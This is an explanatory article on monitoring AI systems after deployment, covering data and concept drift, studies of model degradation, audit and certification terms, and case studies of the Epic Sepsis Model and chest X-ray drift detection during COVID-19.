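# Continuous monitoring and lifecycle assurance for AI systems that change after deployment

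## Why an assessment made at release goes out of date

Most AI systems use machine learning. Developers run a procedure that adjusts a model's numerical parameters until its outputs fit a set of examples, the training data, rather than writing every rule by hand. Before release, they test the model on examples that were not in the training data, score its outputs against the right answers, and decide whether the score is good enough. Deployment, or release, is when people start using the system on real cases. Hospitals, companies and regulators may then rely on the release decision for years. Continuous monitoring and lifecycle assurance are ways of checking that the system still meets its original requirements, from release until retirement.

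AI systems need checking after release because both the systems and the conditions they run in can change. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, lists the usual ways to test a clinical model before use: on records held back from the training data, from a later period in the same health system, or from another institution. Each gives a sound estimate of performance only under conditions like those of the test.

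### Where change comes from

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, distinguishes changes in the AI itself, through learning or updates, from changes in the situations it encounters. Changes in the AI also differ in who makes them, which often determines who knows about them.

Some systems keep learning while in use. A recommendation system may adjust its parameters after every click, so the model running in March differs from the one its developers tested in January, although nobody has released a new version. Systems with fixed parameters can change too. AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks over many steps, often keep notes from one session to the next. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) reports that agents with fixed parameters can become less reliable as this stored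 memory drifts, even while their replies remain well formed.

More often the provider retrains or updates the system. For example, makers of commercial mammogram-reading programs regularly update them after regulatory clearance, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. An update can change individual answers without changing the average score. In *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026), researchers had Google's Gemini classify the same twelve mathematics tasks twice, seven weeks apart, with a known model update in between. Gemini got seven right each time, but three answers changed from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. Twelve tasks are too few to show how common such reversals are, and a language model's answers can also vary from run to run without any update.

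A supplier may also change a component that the system depends on. A firm that builds a customer-service assistant on a rented language model does not control updates to that model, and firms that buy sensors or data feeds do not control changes to those either. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether such a change has occurred. Coteach, a second tool in the mathematics study, lost accuracy over the seven weeks, but the researchers could not determine whether an update to the underlying model was the cause because the version information is not public.

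Finally, the system can stay the same while its inputs, users or surroundings change. *dashi* (2026), which presents a software library for studying such shifts, gives an ageing population and evolving medical guidelines as examples of slow change. The change may also be sudden, as when a system moves from stored data to live use. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers tested one version of Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services, then ran it at 12 sites on 9,266 cases without letting it affect care. The new cases differed enough that the system's threshold, the score above which it flags a case, needed recalibrating.

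Feedback occurs when a system's outputs alter the data it later receives, or the data people later use to judge or retrain it. Suppose a hospital model warns that a patient will deteriorate, and the staff treat the patient early and successfully. The record shows a warning followed by no deterioration, which looks like a false alarm. A developer who retrains the model on such records will teach it that such patients are at low risk, although they were safe only because the warning led to early treatment. Kopanitsa notes that such feedback can invalidate the assumptions behind the original performance figures.

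### Data drift and concept drift

Data drift and concept drift are two ways a system's surroundings can move away from its training data. Let X be the inputs and Y the correct output. Data drift is a change over time in P(X), the distribution of inputs, compared with a reference period or the training data. P(X) describes how often each kind of case turns up. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of each correct output given a particular input. Together these give the joint distribution, P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X), and either factor can change alone. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) uses the name "covariate shift" for a change in P(X) when P(Y|X) stays the same. Some authors call any change in the data "concept drift".

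For example, a telephone helpline might use a model to predict whether a caller will hang up before anyone answers. The model's only input is whether the queue is short or long. At release, 20% of callers face a long queue. Of those, 40% hang up, compared with 10% of callers who face a short queue, so 16% hang up overall.

Suppose the helpline becomes popular and 60% of callers now meet a long queue, while people remain as patient as before. Overall, 28% now hang up, but the model's prediction for each type of caller is still right. This is data drift without concept drift. Concept drift can also happen without data drift. Suppose queues stay as they were, but a recorded message starts telling people in long queues how soon someone will answer, and only 15% of them hang up. The inputs look the same as before, but the model's prediction for every caller in a long queue is now far too high.

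In *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center*, researchers trained models on calls from before a reorganisation of staff and skills, then tested them on later calls. They measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen caller who hangs up than to one who stays. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With basic inputs, the models scored between 0.32 and 0.38, worse than guessing, which the researchers read as a sign of concept drift. Adding operational measures to the inputs raised the score to 0.715 with one algorithm but only 0.549 with another. What counts as concept drift therefore depends partly on the model's inputs. A change in staffing can alter P(Y|X), the relationship between inputs and outcome, if staffing is not among the inputs, but it appears at least partly as a change in P(X), the distribution of the inputs, if staffing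 is included.

Anyone with access to the inputs can look for data drift by statistically comparing current inputs with earlier ones. Confirming concept drift normally requires ground truth, the correct answer used to score an output, which often arrives late or never. For one of the hospital systems that Kopanitsa studied, a confirmed diagnosis took two to eight weeks. Input statistics can also miss a decline in performance. *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) tracks a model that predicts which customers will leave a mobile operator. Within months, its precision, the share of flagged customers who actually left, fell sharply, and neither the drift statistic nor the count of missing values explained the fall.

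### How much quality models lose with age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, made an early attempt to measure the effect of a model's age across several industries. They collected 32 datasets with several years of dated records: flight delays at 15 US airports, closing prices of 11 shares, patient delays at four outpatient facilities, and the temperature and humidity of Basel. They applied four standard types of model to each dataset (a linear regression, a random forest, a boosted-tree model and a simple neural network), giving 128 model-dataset pairs. They then simulated deployment thousands of times, each time picking a random release date, training the model on the year before it, and testing the model on data from some number of days later. They divided the model's mean squared error at that age by its mean squared error at release, so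 a value of 2 means that the error has doubled.

Vela and colleagues observed degradation in 91% of the model-dataset pairs. Some models worsened slowly, while others held steady for a long time and then failed abruptly. In some, the typical error stayed low but the gap between good and bad runs widened. On one dataset, the neural network began to fail after a year of accurate forecasts, while the linear regression trained on the same data stayed accurate. They concluded that data drift could not be the whole explanation, because some models coped with it and others did not.

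The 91% figure is easy to over-read. The paper gives no threshold for what counted as degradation, so the figure does not show how many models became unfit for use. Airports and shares make up 26 of the 32 datasets, and the models were small forecasting models that nobody retrained. Squared error also grows with the quantity being forecast. If a share price doubles, the same percentage error produces four times the squared error, and the paper mentions no correction for this. The figure may also understate degradation, because Vela and colleagues left out datasets with abrupt changes, where they expected the damage to be worse.

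Other tests have found more stable performance. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) forecast processor and memory use on computers over 16 time series and found that forecasting performance stayed roughly constant in most situations but declined gradually on some machines. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a study of Hong Kong public hospitals, trained a mortality model separately on each year of data from 2008 to 2017 and tested every version on 2018 patients. The AUC never fell below 0.85, even for the version trained on ten-year-old data.

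However, AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases, and a model can rank patients well while getting their actual risks wrong. Kopanitsa's July 2026 study shows this in live systems. It followed four AI systems at one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, while nobody altered the models, their thresholds or their intended use. It tracked both AUC and calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme.

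| System | AUC at validation | AUC after six months | Slope at validation | Slope after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: patient deterioration | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis risk | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| C: diagnostic support | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| D: outcome risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

All four systems got worse. In the first six months, system A's AUC fell by only 0.01, but its calibration slope had already fallen to 0.88. Declining calibration was associated much more strongly with missing and late inputs than with changes in patient demographics. The study is observational, and four systems at one organisation are too few to establish a general rate of decline. Part of the early drop may also reflect differences between the validation dataset and live data rather than the systems' age. That is a less likely explanation for the decline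 after six months, which was measured entirely in live use.

*Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from a much larger dataset. The researchers trained three models of surgical risk on 2013 records from US veterans' hospitals and checked them every quarter from 2014 to 2023, on nearly 1.6 million operations. Accuracy and calibration deteriorated in all three. The researchers also tried updating the models whenever calibration slipped. This stabilised the calibration of the models for death and pneumonia but did not restore their accuracy. It repaired both measures in the model for hospital readmission, but lowered that model's sensitivity, the share of actual readmissions it caught, below the level at release. Updates therefore need to be assessed too.

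A good score at release also does not predict that a model will stay accurate for long. Holzinger and Colletti trained image models to tell male from female portraits in American school yearbooks from 1905 to 2013. The most accurate models scored about 93% on portraits from the period their training covered and lost nearly 14 percentage points on later ones. A much simpler model started at 69% and lost about 7 points. The pattern is not universal, since most models lost similarly small amounts of accuracy when sorting scientific papers by subject. The comparison also does not fully separate the effect of a model's design from that of its size. Still, a buyer who chooses the model with the highest score at release may be choosing the one that will lose accuracy fastest.

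Predicting the change has not worked well either. In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) tried to build models for future data by averaging or extrapolating from the parameters of past versions. Across news, satellite images and other tasks, no method consistently beat using the latest model. Since developers cannot count on building a model that lasts, they have to check its performance after release.

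### Who checks, and what each kind of check produces

Monitoring is the repeated measurement of a deployed system's inputs, outputs, performance or harms. The system's operator or provider usually does this, producing a series of figures and alerts. The practice is still unsettled. NIST, the US standards institute, held three workshops with practitioners in 2025 to map the difficulties, and *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, by Rao, Keller and colleagues, sets out the gaps, barriers and open questions.

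In an audit, people with some independence from the work under review examine evidence against set criteria. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), from the European standards body ETSI, describes the conventional sequence. Auditors identify the requirements, plan the work according to risk, gather evidence through interviews, observation and documents, analyse it and report their findings. Later they check whether the organisation has dealt with those findings.

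Conformity assessment determines whether a system meets specified requirements, such as those of a law or standard, and can include an audit. Kuch and Kirmes, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, explain in *AI Certification* that the assessment may be carried out by the maker of a product, an organisation with an interest in using it, or an independent body. It results in a statement of conformity. Certification is narrower because only an independent body can certify, after an accreditation body has confirmed its competence and impartiality. It results in a certificate.

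Assurance means giving others justified confidence, through evidence and argument, that a system meets stated requirements. Developers and operators usually provide it to the people who have to rely on the system, using monitoring, audits and tests. Kapusta and colleagues call the result an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular claim about the system is true. In their framework, the claim covers the system's whole life, so the case needs updating after release.

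The requirements come from several types of document. The ETSI document is a technical specification, which sets out detailed technical requirements or methods and usually has a lighter approval process than a full standard. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request to support EU law. Once the EU has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A management-system standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, governs how an organisation runs its processes.

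A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 concerns the organisation and does not show that any particular model still performs well. Kuch and Kirmes still consider such certificates the only available basis for trust in complex models whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, because a well-run organisation at least monitors the conditions in which its model operates. ETSI puts more weight on the system itself. It criticises traditional conformity assessment for offering only a "snapshot" of compliance and proposes automated, repeated assessment (CABCA) instead. EU and US rules differ on when a change legally obliges a provider to seek a new assessment.

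## A hospital sepsis model: when a fixed model meets changing patients

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Prompt antibiotics and fluids reduce deaths, but early sepsis looks different from one patient to the next and doctors often miss it. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to more than half of US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model to search those records for patients who may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers who later studied the model found weak accuracy, a surge of alerts when COVID-19 arrived, and wide differences between hospitals, and only some of these problems are due to drift.

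### How the alerts work

The first version of the model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. One of its inputs is whether the patient has received antibiotics. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model produces a new score every 20 minutes throughout a hospital stay. The score reflects the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours, according to *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI). When a score reaches the hospital's chosen threshold, staff receive an alert and decide whether to examine, test or treat the patient. A lower threshold catches more cases but causes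 more false alarms. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

Epic developed the model on pooled records from three unnamed healthcare organisations and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* quotes researchers at Michigan who wrote in 2021 that little public information existed about the model's performance and that nobody had published an independent validation. Epic did give its customers the formula and accuracy figures, so a hospital with analysts, data and an agreed definition of sepsis could have tested the model on its own patients.

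### Weak from the start, or worse over time?

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at Michigan published such a test in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that they examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUC was 0.63, which means the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it about 63% of the time. Epic's figures correspond to 76% to 83%.

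Unlike AUC, which describes how well a model ranks patients, sensitivity depends on the alert threshold. It is the share of sepsis cases in which the model raised an alert. Mind Matters (2021), a technology news site, reports that patients developed sepsis in 2,552 stays and that the model raised an alert in 843 of them, a sensitivity of 33%. The model also raised alerts in 6,128 of the 35,903 stays without sepsis. Its specificity, the share of stays without sepsis in which it raised no alert, was therefore 83%. It flagged nearly one stay in five, and 12% of those alerts were correct. Staff who checked each flagged patient once would have had to check eight patients to find one case.

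In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh gave two reasons for the accuracy gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which departments and hospitals use differently. It had also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team measured something different, using a definition closer to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

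None of this is evidence of drift, because the Michigan data began in the year Epic released the model and the study had no earlier, better result from the same hospital for comparison. Accounts of the model often obscure this. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) sets Epic's figures beside an analysis by the news outlet STAT and reports that the algorithm's predictive value dropped significantly over time. Such a decline would be drift, but the difference between Epic's 0.83 and Michigan's 0.63 cannot establish it, because the hospitals, patients and definition of sepsis all differed.

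To show drift, researchers have to score the same model in the same way on earlier and later patients. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* does this for a different sepsis model, trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. Among 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, 11 of them with sepsis, the researchers expected the model to miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than it had among patients from its training years. A hospital can identify a model that was never accurate enough by testing it locally before launch, but it has to repeat the tests to find out whether a model is getting worse.

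### Fewer cases, less reliable alerts

Alerts can become less reliable even when a model is as good as ever at telling patients apart. The share of alerts that are correct, known as the positive predictive value, depends on the prevalence of sepsis, meaning how common it is among the patients the model scores:

correct share = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

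In the Michigan figures, rounded, the model's sensitivity was 33%, its specificity was 83%, and 7% of stays involved sepsis. At those rates, among 10,000 stays, the model flags 231 of the 700 sepsis cases and raises 1,581 false alarms among the other 9,300 stays, so about 13% of alerts are correct. Prevalence might then halve to 3.5%, perhaps because the hospital starts admitting more patients for routine surgery. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the model flags about 116 of the 350 sepsis cases and 1,641 of the 9,650 other stays, and only about 7% of alerts are correct. Staff would then check about 15 patients to find one case, up from about eight.

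A hospital might easily overlook this, because the total number of alerts has fallen by only 3% and sensitivity, specificity and AUC have not changed. It still counts as concept drift, because the probability of sepsis given an alert has changed. For simplicity, the calculation holds sensitivity and specificity fixed. In practice, a change in prevalence usually comes with a change in the kinds of patients admitted, which can shift both.

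### What happened when COVID-19 arrived

The pandemic changed hospital populations within weeks. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts across four health systems, using a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before their first COVID-19 cases, the hospitals held 10,159 patients and the model produced 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after those first cases, the number of patients had fallen by 35% to 6,634, but daily alerts had risen by 43% to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Two weeks after that, the daily count was 1,504.

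The share rose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of their healthier patients stayed away. If the same 953 alerts had come from the smaller population, the share would have risen to 14%. The rest of the increase reflects additional alerts, which could have come from sicker patients, false alarms or both.

At Michigan, nurses reported more alerts than they could manage, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) describe the decision in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. One of them chaired the committee that made it. They call the alerts spurious and attribute them to dataset shift, their term for a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives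 in use. The pandemic had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, since many feverish patients now had a virus. This would be concept drift, in addition to the data drift caused by a different mix of patients.

The evidence that accuracy fell is weaker than the letter suggests. The 24-hospital study did not measure accuracy. COVID-19 can also cause sepsis, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, found such sepsis in 28% of the hospital stays of infected patients at five Massachusetts hospitals. Kamran and colleagues cite a later study of nine hospitals in which the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, despite a large difference in the number of alerts.

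Pausing the alerts may still have been sensible. Staff can act on only so many alerts, even accurate ones, and many hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections. Nurses, rather than a statistical monitor, raised the problem. Finlayson and colleagues recommend both an easy way for clinicians to report predictions that conflict with their judgement and a governance committee that tracks accuracy and watches for changes that could disturb a model. For example, a routine update to the records software can alter the definition of a variable that the model uses.

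### Why it is hard to know whether an alert was right

Tracking a sepsis model's accuracy requires deciding which patients had sepsis, and hospitals have several competing definitions. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Dutta, McMurry and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals in 2024. The share of visits with sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%, and the AUC of the newer version of Epic's model ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. A hospital that switched definitions between two checks could mistake the resulting change for drift.

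A second difficulty is that a standard evaluation may count an alert as a success even when the doctor already suspects sepsis and the alert is of little use. Kamran and colleagues tested the first version on 77,582 stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, using three cut-off times for the scores they counted. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis.

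| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last AUC is slightly worse than guessing. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria. Since the model uses antibiotics as an input, a high score may partly reflect what clinicians have already decided.

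Reliance on doctors' behaviour probably explains only part of the drop. Models also have less information to use earlier in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUC also dropped, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which fits the idea that it relied on doctors' behaviour, but much of the decline would have occurred anyway. The result also depends on which order counts as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. When the researchers excluded only the scores that came after an order for fluids, the AUC was 0.61.

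A third difficulty is that successful treatment can make correct alerts look false. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, of whom 13 would develop sepsis without early treatment. Staff treat them all and prevent five cases. The records then show eight correct alerts and 92 false ones, instead of 13 and 87. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect with a published hospital model. The model's measured AUC fell further when clinicians acted on its predictions more often and when treatment worked better, even though the predictions had not changed. A hospital that mistook this decline for a fault in the model might retrain or abandon a useful tool.

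A stable AUC does not guarantee benefit either. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove that a model can keep or even improve its AUC while its use harms patients. In their example, a cancer centre withholds radiotherapy from patients with poor predicted survival. If those patients would have benefited most from radiotherapy, they die sooner, and the model's predictions look better than before.

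With sepsis, the bias can run in either direction. Epic adopted the Sepsis-3 definition for its newer version, and that definition uses doctors' orders for cultures and antibiotics to identify a suspected infection. An alert that prompts those orders can therefore help get the patient recorded as having sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They consider a large effect unlikely because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the hospitals introduced the newer version.

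The remedies all have drawbacks. A hospital could withhold alerts for randomly chosen patients and measure accuracy among them, but this becomes hard to justify once staff depend on the alerts. It could also record the model's scores without showing them to anyone, which works best before launch. Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many patients would have become ill without the model's influence. In their simulations this recovered the true accuracy, but it requires knowing how well the treatment works and assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both treatment and outcome. So far the method covers only models that make a single prediction per patient, so it can't be used for one that updates its score several times an hour.

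### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic rejected the 2021 findings. In a statement quoted in TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, a spokesperson argued that the researchers had skipped the tuning hospitals should do before launch and had picked a threshold that produced too many false positives. The spokesperson added that the model would likely have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

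The complaint about the threshold is weak. Michigan's threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, a higher one would have missed even more cases, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. The point about the 183 patients is fairer, because they were 7% of the sepsis cases and early treatment could have helped them a great deal. Whether that justifies more than 6,000 false alarms depends on how much staff time each alarm takes and how often it leads to unnecessary antibiotics, which accuracy figures don't measure.

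Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that Epic's model improved patients' outcomes. It reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after the alerts began than before, but it identified patients from billing codes. Staff who are more alert to sepsis may record more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if no additional patients survived. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combines 18 studies of sepsis alerts in general and links the alerts to a 19% lower risk of death.

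Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, and used the Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes. It also let hospitals retrain the model on their own records. In an early evaluation at the emergency department of a hospital serving many low-income patients, Currey and Tarabichi (2025) found an AUC of 0.90 for the new version and 0.77 for the old one.

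Three evaluations from 2026 also covered patients admitted to hospital. Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems that had tuned it to their own data. Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained copy silently. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested Epic's standard copy, without local training, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026). The table compares the three sets of results under the Sepsis-3 definition, at thresholds that caught roughly 60% of cases.

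| Where | Local training | AUC per visit | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Yes | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | Yes | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory, Georgia | Yes | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | Yes | 0.92 | 20% |
| Mass General Brigham | Yes | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tufts Medicine | No | 0.86 | 14.5% |

The new version is clearly better. In the four-system study, the old version ran silently on the same patients. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version's was higher at every site. The new version also depends less on doctors having acted first. At Mass General Brigham, leaving out scores recorded after an order for blood cultures or antibiotics did not lower its AUC under Sepsis-3. Leaving out scores recorded after a lactate test lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75, still far above the first version's 0.47, although the two studies used different patients and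 definitions. Dutta and colleagues also checked the AUC weekly for almost six months and saw no drift. That is a short period, and nobody was acting on the scores, so the check could not show any effect of the alerts themselves.

False alarms remain the main problem, and per-visit figures understate them. For each visit, researchers usually take the highest score before sepsis began, or the highest of the whole stay if it never did. But staff see repeated scores, many of them from patients who are days away from sepsis or will never have it. When Tuttle and colleagues tested hour by hour whether the scores predicted sepsis within eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and the number of false alerts per true alert rose from 6 to 24.

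Researchers disagree about how to handle repeated alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing further alerts for a patient for some hours after the first, which greatly reduced the total number of alerts in their simulation. Tuttle and colleagues found that silencing alerts for eight hours cut the AUC to 0.53, close to guessing, probably because early false alarms suppressed later alerts when sepsis was near. A hospital that wants fewer interruptions should therefore test the silencing rule together with the model.

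### Do hospitals check for themselves?

The four-system study is a strong reason to test locally. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, while Emory needed 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could have far more missed cases or false alarms than it expected. The evaluation also excluded 30% of Michigan's patients with sepsis because they met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on scores at that stage, so the reported sensitivity does not cover these patients.

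Wong and colleagues write that health systems nevertheless commonly introduce sepsis prediction tools without validating them internally, citing a 2025 study in *Health Affairs* by Nong and colleagues on how US hospitals use and evaluate predictive models. A hospital that tests a model before launch will still not detect later drift unless it repeats the test. A better version also doesn't help until a hospital installs it. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still ran the first.

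## Chest X-ray classifiers during COVID-19: detecting change without knowing the right answers

A chest X-ray classifier scores each image for several findings, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart. As with sepsis, a hospital often has no quick, reliable record of which scores were right, and paying radiologists to label images is expensive. Hospitals therefore look for signs of change in the images and scores alone. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested whether this approach would detect the arrival of COVID-19. Their detector raised an alarm, somewhat late, while the classifier's measured accuracy hardly changed.

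The study used 239,235 frontal X-rays of 78,542 adults, taken between January 2016 and December 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. The researchers fine-tuned a public classifier on 10,000 images from the first half of 2016 to score 14 findings. For ground truth, they used a program that extracts the same findings from radiologists' written reports. From March 2020, the pandemic made hazy patches in both lungs, previously uncommon, a frequent finding, and fewer patients came in with other illnesses. Both changes were obvious to radiologists, so a useful detector should find them too.

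### Comparing shares: the Population Stability Index

The simplest detectors compare one quantity at a time. Banks have used them for years because a lender may wait 12 months to learn whether a borrower defaults. In the meantime, it can check whether current applicants resemble the people in the data behind its credit model. The most widely used measure is the Population Stability Index (PSI), according to du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. The analyst divides a quantity into bins, then compares each bin's share of the training data, p, with its share of the live data, q:

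PSI = sum over bins of (q − p) × ln(q/p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A bin adds zero if its share is unchanged and a positive amount if its share has risen or fallen. Suppose a hospital sorts its patients into four age bands that each made up a quarter of the training data.

| Age band | Training share p | Live share q | (q − p) × ln(q/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |
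| Second | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| Third | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| Oldest | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.23 |

A common rule of thumb treats a PSI below 0.1 as no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change and anything higher as a substantial one. The hospital's PSI of 0.23 is just below the threshold for a substantial change. The oldest band contributes 60% of the total because its share had the largest proportional fall. If that share had fallen to zero, the PSI would have been infinite.

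Du Pisanie and colleagues criticise the rule of thumb because it ignores the number of bins and the size of the samples. Two random samples from the same population rarely have exactly the same share of cases in every bin, so the PSI is usually above zero even when nothing has changed. In that situation, with B bins and samples of n and m cases, PSI divided by (1/n + 1/m) roughly follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, a result that *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) uses to check experiments on websites. That distribution has a mean of B − 1, so chance alone produces an average PSI of about (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m).

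With 10 bins and two samples of 100 patients, this comes to 9 × 0.02 = 0.18. By the same approximation, about four in five such comparisons would exceed 0.1 and nearly one in five would exceed 0.25, even if nothing had changed. With two samples of 10,000, the expected value is 0.002. The hospital's 0.23 from four age bands would therefore be strong evidence of change if each sample had 10,000 patients, but with 20 patients in each it would be less than the 0.3 expected by chance.

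Significance tests take sample size into account, but with large samples they can flag changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose customers go from 50% male to 50.5% male, with 100,000 customers in each sample. Under a standard test, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance is 0.15%, so the change is almost certainly real. But it is too small to matter, and the PSI is only 0.0001. A monitoring team needs to know both how large a change is and whether chance could explain it.

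### Comparing whole images

Kore and colleagues condensed each 224 × 224 pixel image before looking for change. Comparing more than 50,000 pixels one by one would not work, because a patient who stands slightly to the left changes most of them. One detector used an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress images and rebuild them, to reduce each image to 512 numbers. A second used the classifier's own 14 scores, and a third combined both sets of numbers.

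They then needed a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same population. They chose maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which works in four steps:

1. Score the similarity of every pair of images, from near 0 for very different lists of numbers to 1 for identical ones.
2. Add the average similarity within the old set to the average within the new set, and subtract twice the average similarity between the sets. The result is close to zero if the sets are alike.
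3. Pool all the images, deal them at random into two new sets, and repeat the calculation many times.
4. Find the share of random deals that gave a result at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value, and a value below 0.05 counts as an alarm.

For the pandemic test, the researchers compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from a later one, with a 30-day gap between the periods, and moved both windows through the data. The combined detector picked up the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, with a delay. The researchers report this result only for the combined detector, so the separate contributions of images and scores are unknown. The classifier's AUC, averaged over the 14 findings, stayed roughly level throughout.

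The steady AUC offers only limited reassurance. COVID-19 was not among the 14 findings, so the AUC could not show whether the model failed to recognise the new disease. The ground truth came from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can also affect labels extracted by software. Averaging also hides changes in individual findings. When the researchers artificially altered the mix of hospital sites, the averaged measures moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings were more sensitive.

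Those artificial tests also showed that sensitivity depends strongly on which patients are added. With 4,000 images in each set, the combined detector registered a change when patients aged 18 to 35 replaced 5% of the newer set, but patients over 65 had to replace 30%. Part of the gap arises because older patients were already 62% of the population, so replacing 30% of the set with them raises their share only to 73%. A group's existing share does not explain every difference, however, because the detector was more sensitive to extra inpatients than to extra outpatients, even though inpatients were three times as common. Kore and colleagues see this as a possible source of inequity, since a hospital may learn of changes affecting some groups later than others.

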